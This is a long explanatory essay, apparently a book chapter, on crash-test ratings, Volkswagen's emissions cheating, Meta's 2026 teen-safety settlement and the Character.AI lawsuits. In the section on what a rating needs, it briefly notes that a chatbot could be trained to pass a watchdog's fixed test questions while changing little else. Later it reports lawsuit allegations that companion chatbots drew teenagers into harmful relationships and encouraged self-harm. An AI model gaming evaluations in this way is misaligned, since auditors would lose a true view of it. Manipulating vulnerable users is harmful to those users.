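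Some buyers probably chose the Volvo S60 because of its crash-test rating. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, interviewed managers at 206 of Volvo's 314 US dealerships. S60 sales rose 41% between the week before the results and the week after, but the week before was unusually slow. Among dealers who gave figures for all four weeks, sales rose only 16% between two weeks before the results and the week after, from 317 to 369. Total Volvo sales fell over the same period, however, so the S60's share of them rose from about 30% to 39%. The survey covers only a few weeks, and the institute that produced the rating also paid for the survey.

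### The side that nobody tested

The institute tested only the driver's side at first, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. In 2016 its engineers crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor.

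The RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger's door opened. Three years earlier the RAV4 had scored poor on the driver's side too, and Toyota had said it was working on the problem, according to *IIHS 2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test*, so it had evidently fixed the side that the institute tested.

This is good evidence that the rating caused the redesigns. If manufacturers had been getting better at building cars in general, the passenger's side should have improved too. The institute also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other model, and both did well. It pointed out that countries where people drive on the left test that side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. That reason didn't apply to the small-overlap test, which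 no other organisation ran.

David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. So it was partly sensible that the two sides differed. But passengers had no way of knowing about the difference, because a few extra millimetres of metal can't be seen from outside. Even after engineers removed the bumper covers, only two of the seven vehicles looked different on the two sides, and two that looked symmetrical still performed much worse on the passenger's side.

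The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first group had a marginal or poor structure. Rear seats had been neglected for longer. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reported that in cars from 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back has a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than one in the front. This was because manufacturers had put better belts and other restraints in the front, where the dummy sat, and not because the rear seat had become more dangerous.

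### Whether fewer people died

The institute's 2023 study measured how often drivers died in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for driver age and sex, it found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could easily be due to chance.

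The 12% figure is an average over all frontal crashes, because federal databases do not identify small-overlap crashes. The institute had earlier estimated that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in cars that did well in the older test. If all of the benefit came from that quarter, the risk in such crashes would have fallen by roughly half. The reductions are larger for the older tests, and IIHS (2025) puts them at 46% for head-on crashes between similar vehicles, using the original frontal test, and 70% for crashes into the driver's side.

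The institute was evaluating its own work, and cars with good ratings tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain some of the difference. Even so, most campaigns for safer products can't show a reduction in deaths. The benefit also spreads slowly because people keep their old cars. Six years after the small-overlap test began, only 14% of cars on American roads had a good rating.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more basic objection in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. A driver who feels better protected may drive faster or brake later, which would offset some of the benefit and endanger other people. Peltzman concluded that the federal standards had not reduced total deaths. In his analysis, fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents.

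The 12% figure does not rebut Peltzman's argument, because it counts deaths per crash and could stay the same even if drivers of good-rated cars crashed twice as often. Deaths per registered car would rise with the extra crashes, and the institute has calculated that rate about every three years since 1989. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Driver death rates remain higher among small cars* (2020) reports that the average fell steadily from the 1970s to 28 driver deaths per million cars a year for 2011 models. Such a long decline is hard to explain if riskier driving cancels everything engineers do, though belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving also helped.

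The rate then rose to 30 for 2014 models and 36 for 2017 models, while manufacturers were improving their small-overlap scores. Riskier driving and heavier traffic in a recovering economy may both have contributed. The rise shows that more cars can earn good ratings even as the roads become more dangerous.

Seat-belt laws allow a better test of Peltzman's idea, because states adopted them at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared the states in a 2003 article and found that greater belt use reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that professional racing drivers did drive more recklessly as their cars became safer, as Peltzman predicted, but not enough to cancel the benefit. Drivers probably respond even less to a stronger door pillar,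 because most do not know they have one.

Peltzman's worry about pedestrians is harder to dismiss, because crash ratings measure how well a car protects the people inside it. The institute introduced a pedestrian test only in 2019, after pedestrian deaths had been rising for a decade. The test covered automatic braking systems, which reduce crashes with pedestrians by about a quarter.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

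Exhaust fumes harm people outside the car. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) help form smog, and diesel engines produce more of them than petrol engines do. Controlling them can reduce a car's power or fuel economy. The owner would lose the power or pay for the extra fuel, while everyone who breathes the city's air would share the benefit. Even a buyer who knew exactly how much a diesel car emitted would have had little selfish reason to choose a cleaner one.

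Governments therefore set limits and required manufacturers to pass a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had seen reports that European diesels passed such tests but polluted far more on the road. It hired a team at West Virginia University to find out whether this also happened in the United States. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by one of the researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019), who also credits luck and the persistence of California's regulator.

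Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down hills. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, which appear in the report as Vehicles A, B and C and are named in the slides. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens were under the limit in California's official laboratory. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on the road except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

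Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements did not explain why the Volkswagens' emissions were so different in the laboratory. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for Congress, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually found software in the cars that recognised the test and switched on emission controls that did not operate fully in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted installing it in nearly half a million American cars, and as many as 11 million worldwide reportedly had it. Yacobucci notes that the BMW's results make it hard to argue that Volkswagen had no technical alternative.

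Regulators had good reason to expect such a trick. The EPA had been finding devices that defeat emission controls since the 1970s, and in 1973 it accused Volkswagen of using them. Yet after approving a car, the agency relied mainly on manufacturers to test it again, and checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Those checks missed the software because it was designed to detect laboratory tests and lower emissions during them. European regulators relied more on government testing before sale, but they also missed the software.

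The researchers and regulators depended on each other. The university could measure exhaust, but only regulators such as the EPA and California could make Volkswagen explain the results or recall cars. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle US civil claims. The EPA had also told manufacturers in September 2015 that it might add further tests to look for defeat devices. European officials were already preparing on-road tests for new cars with a working group, and members of that group supplied data for a larger study by ICCT (2014). The West Virginia team went on to test five Fiat Chrysler diesels in the laboratory and on the road, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

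Even after the penalties, it is unclear whether cheating is profitable. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, points out that Volkswagen is still a giant of its industry and argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen's survival is weak evidence for this, since a company can survive a decision that cost it billions. But the cheating software worked for about seven years before regulators exposed it, and the threat of penalties that far off may not do much to deter a manager who expects to have moved on by then.

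### What a rating needs

Toyota and Volkswagen both designed products around a test, but the public benefited much more from Toyota's changes. The RAV4's stronger driver's side protects drivers in any similar crash on the road, while Volkswagen's exhaust was clean mainly in the laboratory. Toyota's work was incomplete, and a second test was enough to expose the gap.

A rating has to be repeatable, or manufacturers will dispute it and buyers will be unable to compare products. But repeatability also helped Volkswagen cheat, because software can recognise a test that always follows the same pattern. A car's structure cannot recognise a crash test, so crash tests are safer to standardise than emissions tests. Chatbots are software too, and a developer could train one to do well on a watchdog's fixed list of questions while changing little else. The remedy that worked for diesels was to measure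 their emissions in ordinary use, on routes the manufacturer had not chosen. Outside auditors of AI developers would need similar freedom to choose what they examine.

Buyers also have to understand the result and care about the harm. A rating of "Poor" beside a picture of a crushed footwell is easy to understand, and drivers care because their own legs could be injured. Most people don't understand a figure for NOx in grams per kilometre or care about the harm from those emissions. Publishing the figure more prominently might persuade some environmentally minded buyers, but the rest would pay for cleaner air only if a legal limit made them.

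Once every car earns a good rating, the rating no longer helps anyone choose, much as users in the media game stop paying for reports when nearly all products are safe. IIHS therefore retires old tests and adds harder ones. All 20 small SUVs in one group had good ratings in its original side test but varied widely in a tougher version, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. Only four of the first 18 small SUVs in its new whiplash test earned a good rating.

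## Meta and teenagers: from an advertiser boycott to a $17 billion settlement

Facebook and Instagram are free, so parents have no subscription to cancel. Meta, which owns both apps, earns nearly all of its money from advertisers, who pay to reach their users. A car maker can charge more for a safer car, but if a safety measure gets teenagers to spend less time on Instagram, Meta has fewer advertisements to sell.

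### The 2020 advertiser boycott

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook. Civil rights and consumer groups had asked them to do so for a month in protest at hate speech and misinformation. The organisers included the NAACP and Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for parents. Unilever and Verizon took part, and the campaign was widely reported. Facebook, as Meta was then called, made some concessions. It began to label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy, and it banned more kinds of hateful advertisement.

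The boycott had little visible effect on the company's revenue. Facebook told investors that advertising revenue in the first three weeks of July grew at about the same rate as the previous quarter's 10%. Revenue for July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. It might have grown faster without the boycott, since the pandemic was pushing shops online. But Facebook had millions of advertisers, and the hundred largest supplied only 16% of its revenue. King found that boycotts are more likely to succeed against companies whose sales and reputation have already declined, and Facebook's sales were rising.

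The boycott was also about hate speech, not teenagers' use of the apps. Advertisers have their own reason to complain about hate speech, because they don't want their advertisements beside racist posts, but companies that pay to reach teenagers have much less reason to want them to log off at night.

### Haugen's documents

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. In one document, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

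About two weeks after the first articles, Instagram paused work on Instagram Kids, a version for children under 13. In May, attorneys general from 44 states and territories had asked the company to drop the project, so Haugen's documents were not the only pressure. The company also gave up little by pausing, because Instagram Kids had no users yet. Instagram itself, which teenagers were already using, stayed much the same.

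The documents probably mattered more for what governments did next. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, traces the 2026 settlement to a nationwide investigation of Instagram that the office helped lead from 2021. The states sued in October 2023 and could then demand Meta's records, including the rest of the research whose existence Haugen had made public. According to EPIC, a privacy group, their case relied heavily on the internal research and messages they obtained.

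A federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) explains that the states avoided this protection by suing over the design of Meta's apps and what Meta had told the public about them. Meta asked the federal court in California to dismiss the claims. After a hearing in April 2024, the judge let much of the consumer protection case go ahead, according to the ruling on FindLaw.

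### Teen Accounts

In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram. These accounts were private by default, limited who could message teenagers, reminded them to leave after 60 minutes and muted notifications at night. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but Congress was also considering a child safety bill and Britain had already passed one, so it is hard to say which of them led Meta to act.

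Many of the protections did not work well. Arturo Béjar, a former leader of child safety work at Meta, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features with researchers from New York University and Northeastern University. Their 2025 report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, concluded that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine partly worked and eight worked as Meta had described. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Béjar is a prominent critic who later testified against the company, and the count gives trivial features the same weight as important ones. Still, reminders that teenagers can dismiss with one tap were unlikely to change much.

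### The trials of 2026

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta separately from the other states, and his case reached a jury first. In March 2026 the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026), and Meta said it would appeal. A day later a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. In August the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, for a fund to reduce harm to young people.

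New Mexico's two awards come to $942 million for a state with about 2.1 million people. If every state won as much per resident, Meta would owe roughly $150 billion. Other juries might not have agreed, and the awards might not have survived appeal, but the figure suggests why the next trial was dangerous for Meta. It opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states wanted about $200 billion in penalties, as well as changes to the apps.

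Meta settled on 26 August, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers on the details and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement took effect on 27 August.

### What Meta will pay

Reports put the total anywhere from $12 billion to $18 billion, because they include different payments. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the sums in the agreement:

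| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $11.66 billion | Ten guaranteed yearly payments to the states and territories |
| $0.53 billion | $75 million towards the states' costs, and $459 million to settle older claims that Facebook shared users' data with outsiders |
| $12.19 billion | All guaranteed payments (the two amounts above) |
| $5.02 billion | Ten further yearly payments, due only if Meta's rivals accept similar duties |
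| $17.21 billion | The most Meta could pay under the agreement |

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion. That probably includes a separate settlement with Texas, since AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reaches about $18 billion by adding the Texas settlement to the multistate one. Klibanoff's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026) reports that Texas gets $1 billion, along with its own two-hour limit for teenagers and stricter age checks.

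Counts of the parties vary for similar reasons. *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (Georgia Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, 51 in all. Some reports give 52, probably by adding Texas, while others mention only the 29 states that had sued in the federal court. Florida and New Mexico stayed out altogether. Florida's attorney general said the others had settled for "peanuts". Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what New Mexico had already won in court, which included a ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between Meta's AI chatbots and minors.

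States may spend the money on youth mental health, after-school programmes, crisis lines and similar projects, but they don't have to. Matthew Lawrence, a guest on *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), compared this with the tobacco settlements, some of which paid for police gymnasiums.

### Limits that a teenager cannot switch off

Under the settlement, Meta must lock teenagers out of Facebook and Instagram after two hours of combined use a day, and between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen either limit. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes, mute most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

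Messaging and videos at least 22 minutes long do not count toward the two hours, but Meta may not suggest either to a teenager who has just run out of time. All of a teenager's accounts share one allowance, and Meta must look for accounts that the teenager has not linked.

These rules are much stricter than the reminders in Teen Accounts, but the feed changes less. By default, Instagram still chooses posts by predicting what will keep each user watching. Meta only has to offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and repeat the offer every 90 days. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, another of Hendrix's guests, said that very few users change such a setting. Infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls, also stays.

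Meetali Jain, who runs the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects that the settlement relies too much on parental controls. "We shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids," she said in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Her criticism applies less to the time limit, which protects teenagers whose parents do nothing because it stays in place unless a parent weakens it. It applies more to autoplay, which stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off, and so will probably stay on for most of the teenagers who have the least help at home.

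None of the main product deadlines had passed by early December 2026. The interruptions and the chronological feed are due in late December, most other changes in late February 2027, and the age checks by late August. If rivals do not join, Meta has to keep the time and night limits for only five years.

### Checking everyone's age

Meta can't limit teenagers' use unless it knows which users are teenagers, and many teenagers give a false birthday. The settlement therefore requires Meta to estimate or check the age of every user in the participating states, a process called age assurance. Meta can use an outside company's method or build its own, and an accredited tester must check each method every year.

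The settlement limits the share of teenagers whom an age-check method may mistake for adults, which could let them get adult accounts. For outside methods, the maximum is 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. For Meta's own methods, it starts at 14% of the older group and 7% of the younger one, then falls to 10% and 5% after two years. To stop teenagers from repeating a face scan until it classifies them as adults, Meta must limit them to three attempts a day and six in two years with each method.

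If Meta has not assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager, even if they say they are 40. It must also treat anyone who refuses an extra check as a teenager. An adult who wants the full app may therefore have to scan their face or show an identity document.

The magazine Reason argued against New Mexico's demand for age verification because once a platform knows who owns each account, governments can monitor speech more easily and thieves have more to steal. The settlement limits these risks by requiring Meta to delete data it collected only for age checks once it no longer needs them, but users have to trust Meta to do so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the settlement a bad deal for teenagers and for everyone else on social media.

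*A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) also argues that the First Amendment would prevent states from imposing many of these rules by law, so the states get them by private agreement, which users whose speech is at stake have little chance to challenge. Teenagers use Instagram for news and politics as well as for selfies, and the midnight block applies to all of these uses. Anyone who thinks courts would strike down a law with the same rules will see the settlement as a way for attorneys general to escape a limit on government power, but many parents see it as the first protection to arrive despite Congress's failure to act.

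### An auditor the public may never hear from

An outside auditor will check whether Meta does what it promised. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor can interview staff, examine systems and raw data, read internal documents and report concerns directly to the states. Watchdogs that test Instagram from outside have no comparable access.

The auditor has less power over what happens after the audit. If the audit finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. The states also apparently must keep the reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit. If so, parents could not use the reports the way car buyers use crash-test ratings, to decide whether Instagram is safe enough for their child.

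It is also unclear what the auditor will measure. The auditor could confirm that Meta showed every required reminder without learning whether anyone slept better. Béjar wants independent measurements of the harm young people report, rather than Meta's account of what they experience. Hendrix's guests shared this worry, although Cooper pointed out that the agreement doesn't prevent the states and the auditor from measuring harm if they put it in the work plan.

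### Getting the rivals to join

Limits on Meta's apps alone could push teenagers to other apps. Meta gave this as its reason for wanting other companies to adopt the same rules: "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." Meta has an obvious interest in restricting its competitors, but teenagers switching apps would be a problem for the states too.

Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and co-authors estimated how much the settlement's rules would limit teenagers' app use by applying them to records of past use. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports that Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on five large platforms. A two-hour cap on Meta's apps would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers, while a cap across all five platforms would have affected 63.1%. On nights when teenagers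 were online after midnight, blocking Meta's apps would have removed 10 minutes of use, while blocking all five platforms would have removed 37 minutes.

These figures are upper limits, as Hale says, because they assume that a blocked teenager does not find another way in. They also do not show how many teenagers would switch apps, since nobody had blocked them yet. A teenager who loses ten minutes of Instagram at night could easily spend them on YouTube instead.

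The settlement is meant to deal with this by tying some of Meta's duties to those of Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta would face stricter rules if all three accepted equivalent limits and age checks, with independent audits for at least five years. They could do so by settling with a state, by coming under a law with the same requirements, or by adopting the rules voluntarily and getting an auditor to certify them. Meta would then have to limit teenagers to one hour on each app, within the existing two-hour total, and extend the night block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. These duties could last for the full ten years.

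Meta would also owe up to $5.02 billion more, but only if its richest rivals pay too. Among the three rivals, each one with annual profits above $10 billion must owe a state at least as much as Meta's extra payments to that state. A group of states can also meet this condition together. Meta describes the condition more simply, saying that half of its extra money depends on a matching payment from YouTube and half on one from TikTok.

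This gives the states a strong reason to pursue the other companies. Keller describes it as a corporation paying officials "a bounty" to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent. The rivals have much less reason to agree, since they would pay billions and lose some of their teenage audience. Calvert thinks they might agree to avoid being sued later, in which case the clause's effect would depend on how seriously they take the states' threat to sue.

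Meta's side of the bargain looks cheap. The extra payments would cost it about $500 million a year, or 0.25% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. If limits on TikTok and YouTube kept even a small part of Meta's audience from leaving, Meta could gain more than it pays.

On 25 November, Spangler reported that the settlement still did not cover any of Meta's rivals. TikTok had made a separate deal with Alabama in September, under which it pays $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. TikTok's promises about its product resemble Meta's, sometimes word for word, but Keller finds them considerably weaker, so it is doubtful that they amount to the equivalent duties the clause requires.

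According to Bansal and Hendrix, if a rival settles comparable claims on better terms, Meta can get the same treatment. If that applies to product rules as well as money, a weaker deal for TikTok could also loosen the rules for Meta, which had hoped to impose them on TikTok. Stricter terms can spread too, since any that Meta accepts in one participating state must apply in the rest within 30 days.

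A new competitor could undo the arrangement even after everyone had joined. The agreement counts an app as a new entrant if, for four months in a row, it has at least five million American teenage users who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. The app must also offer the same kind of sharing and entertainment as the existing platforms. Unless it accepted equivalent duties, industry-wide adoption would end, and so would Meta's stricter limits. This protects Meta from competing under a one-hour limit against a popular app with no limit, but it also means that a start-up could loosen the rules for teenagers who never use its app.

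AI chatbots do not count as new entrants, however popular they become, so the scheme does not cover a teenager who leaves Instagram to talk to a chatbot until two in the morning. Even if every company adopted the scheme, their time limits would be separate. A teenager could still spend five hours a day on social media, with one hour each on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat and two on Meta's apps. Hale's estimate of 63.1% appears to assume a single two-hour cap across all the platforms, which the settlement would not impose.

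### Did the prospect of paying work?

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". The timing supports him. Years of bad publicity, Senate hearings and complaints from parents had not produced a time limit that teenagers couldn't switch off, but Meta accepted one in the second week of a trial that could have cost it $200 billion. The trial was not the only threat, since Steyer also mentioned a bill before California's legislature, but both could have legally forced Meta to act.

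Critics doubt that Meta paid enough to regret what it did. Each of the ten yearly payments is at most $1.67 billion, about 0.8% of the company's 2025 revenue, which is why Fortune calls the settlement a 1% tax. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* puts a year's payment at about ten days of Meta's profit. Meta expected to record about $10 billion of the cost in the third quarter of 2026, which is harder to ignore but still less than a fifth of one quarter's advertising revenue.

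The size of the payment matters mainly as a warning to other companies. Meta owes the guaranteed money whether or not teenagers are safer, so the payments give it no further reason to improve Instagram. The court's order does give it a reason, because a judge can enforce the new product rules. A larger payment without those rules would have protected teenagers less.

Lawrence suspects that Meta got something it wanted. He calls the deal "a Trojan horse" because it lets the industry steer towards rules it can accept and might keep out new platforms built on a different business model. He may be right, but Meta could have adopted such rules before the trial if it had wanted them. More likely, Meta accepted limits it could no longer avoid and then tried to extend them to its competitors.

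The legal pressure was also slow. A girl who was 13 when Haugen's documents came out in 2021 will be an adult before Meta has to enforce the two-hour limit. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers will not get five to seven years to work out how to treat young users. State attorneys general have already sued OpenAI.

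## Character.AI: from a mother's lawsuit to bankruptcy

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company. It plays a character, such as a friend, lover or therapist, for as long as the user wants to go on. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded one of the best-known services, Character.AI, in 2021. Its users can write their own characters or talk to ones other users wrote. Some conversations last for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and the company stores every exchange.

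Those long conversations were both the product's appeal and its main danger. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that some experts think people form emotional bonds with chatbots because the programs seem human, talk at length and remember personal details. Ford could add a seat belt without making a car drive worse, but a companion chatbot that responded less warmly whenever a lonely user became attached would lose much of what that user came for.

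### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the app, along with its founders and Google. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises her complaint, which alleged that a manipulative chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. No court decided whether that was true. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the company would probably have contested the connection at trial.

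Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

She also had to consider whether a chatbot is a product. Under product liability law, an injured person can win damages from the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have been reluctant to apply them to ideas. Two readers of a mushroom guide became seriously ill after relying on it and sued the publisher. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that the information in a book was not a product.

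Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design. Garcia could argue that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages, for example, but not because of the ideas its characters expressed. The states took a similar route against Meta when they sued over how Instagram works instead of what people post there. Design and expression are harder to separate in a chatbot, because a character's declaration of love is both an expression and a result of how the company built and trained the program.

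Conway's ruling was preliminary, made on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. Even so, it made a large payment more likely and gave later plaintiffs a way to frame their cases. Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold AI developers strictly liable, and he may still be right, since no appeals court has ruled on Conway's approach.

### Why the company stopped teenagers from chatting

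On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with characters.

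The company attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It did not credit the lawsuits, but it had an obvious reason not to while defending itself in court. Garcia had sued a year earlier, and Character.AI had responded with smaller changes. It announced pop-up messages about suicide prevention on the day she sued, a separate model for teenagers that December, and weekly reports for parents the following March. So her lawsuit alone did not produce the ban, at least not quickly.

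The pressure increased in the five months before the announcement. Conway's ruling came in May. In September more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began questioning seven companies about chatbots and children. In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting after a reporter told it she was a child. California adopted a law on companion chatbots that month, and on 28 October two US senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors. The company announced its plan the next day, too soon for the bill to have prompted it, though the company may have known the bill was coming.

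Because these pressures came at the same time, it is impossible to say how much each one mattered. The federal inquiry can't fully explain Character.AI's response, because Meta was also under scrutiny and chose a milder one, controls that would let parents block its AI characters. Unlike Meta, Character.AI faced several lawsuits over its only important product. The lawsuits are therefore a likely reason it went further, even if regulators determined the timing.

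The ban may also have cost Character.AI little. The company said in 2025 that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18. A year later, state attorneys general counted 2.1 million accounts registered to minors among 21 million in the United States, about the same share. The true share was probably higher, since children often claim to be older than they are, but those who did could keep chatting unless the company caught them. Meta earns more from advertisements when a teenager stays longer, but Character.AI had to pay for more computing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that these costs rise with every conversation. A teenager who talked for hours and never subscribed may well have cost the company more than they brought in.

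### Whether the ban worked

To enforce the ban, Character.AI used software that estimated users' ages from their behaviour on the app, and tools from Persona, an identity-checking company. Users whose age was still unclear might have to scan their face or show an identity document. Meetali Jain, whose group represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but complained that the company had not explained how it would make the age checks work or protect users' privacy.

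Her doubts were reasonable. In December 2025, less than two weeks after the ban took effect, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that its staff had easily reached the adult version by lying about their age. When they told a chatbot they wanted to die, the app showed a link to mental health resources, but they could close it and keep chatting.

That was a quick check by adults, and software that judges age from behaviour might have caught a real 14-year-old after a few days of conversation. A proper test would measure how many teenagers the system mistakes for adults, as Meta's settlement requires. Nobody had set Character.AI a maximum error rate, because the ban was voluntary. The ban almost certainly stopped some teenagers, especially those who had given their real age, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

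It is even harder to tell whether the teenagers who lost access were better off, because there is no data on where they went. Jain warned that cutting them off suddenly could hurt those who had become dependent on a character. Others had plenty of alternatives. In a Pew Research Center survey taken shortly before the announcement, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI, while 59% used ChatGPT. Common Sense Media had found in July that 72% had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. A teenager who moved to ChatGPT would at least have found a product that wasn't designed mainly for role-play, but one who moved to a small companion app might have found fewer safeguards than before.

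Adults could still talk to the characters. Jain objected that the features that make people dependent on a chatbot also affect adults, and the ban did not change those features.

### The settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* counts her case and four related ones. In one of the related cases, a Texas family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the terms are confidential.

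By settling, the families avoided years of appeals, and they did so while Google, which could certainly pay, was still a defendant. But no jury would decide whether the design had caused the harm, and internal documents that might have come out at trial stayed private. Because outsiders don't know the settlement amount or how much of it Google paid, other AI companies can't easily use the case to judge what such a lawsuit would cost them.

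The next day, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, and that it had used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants, which became more important once the company ran out of money.

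### Why the company failed

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

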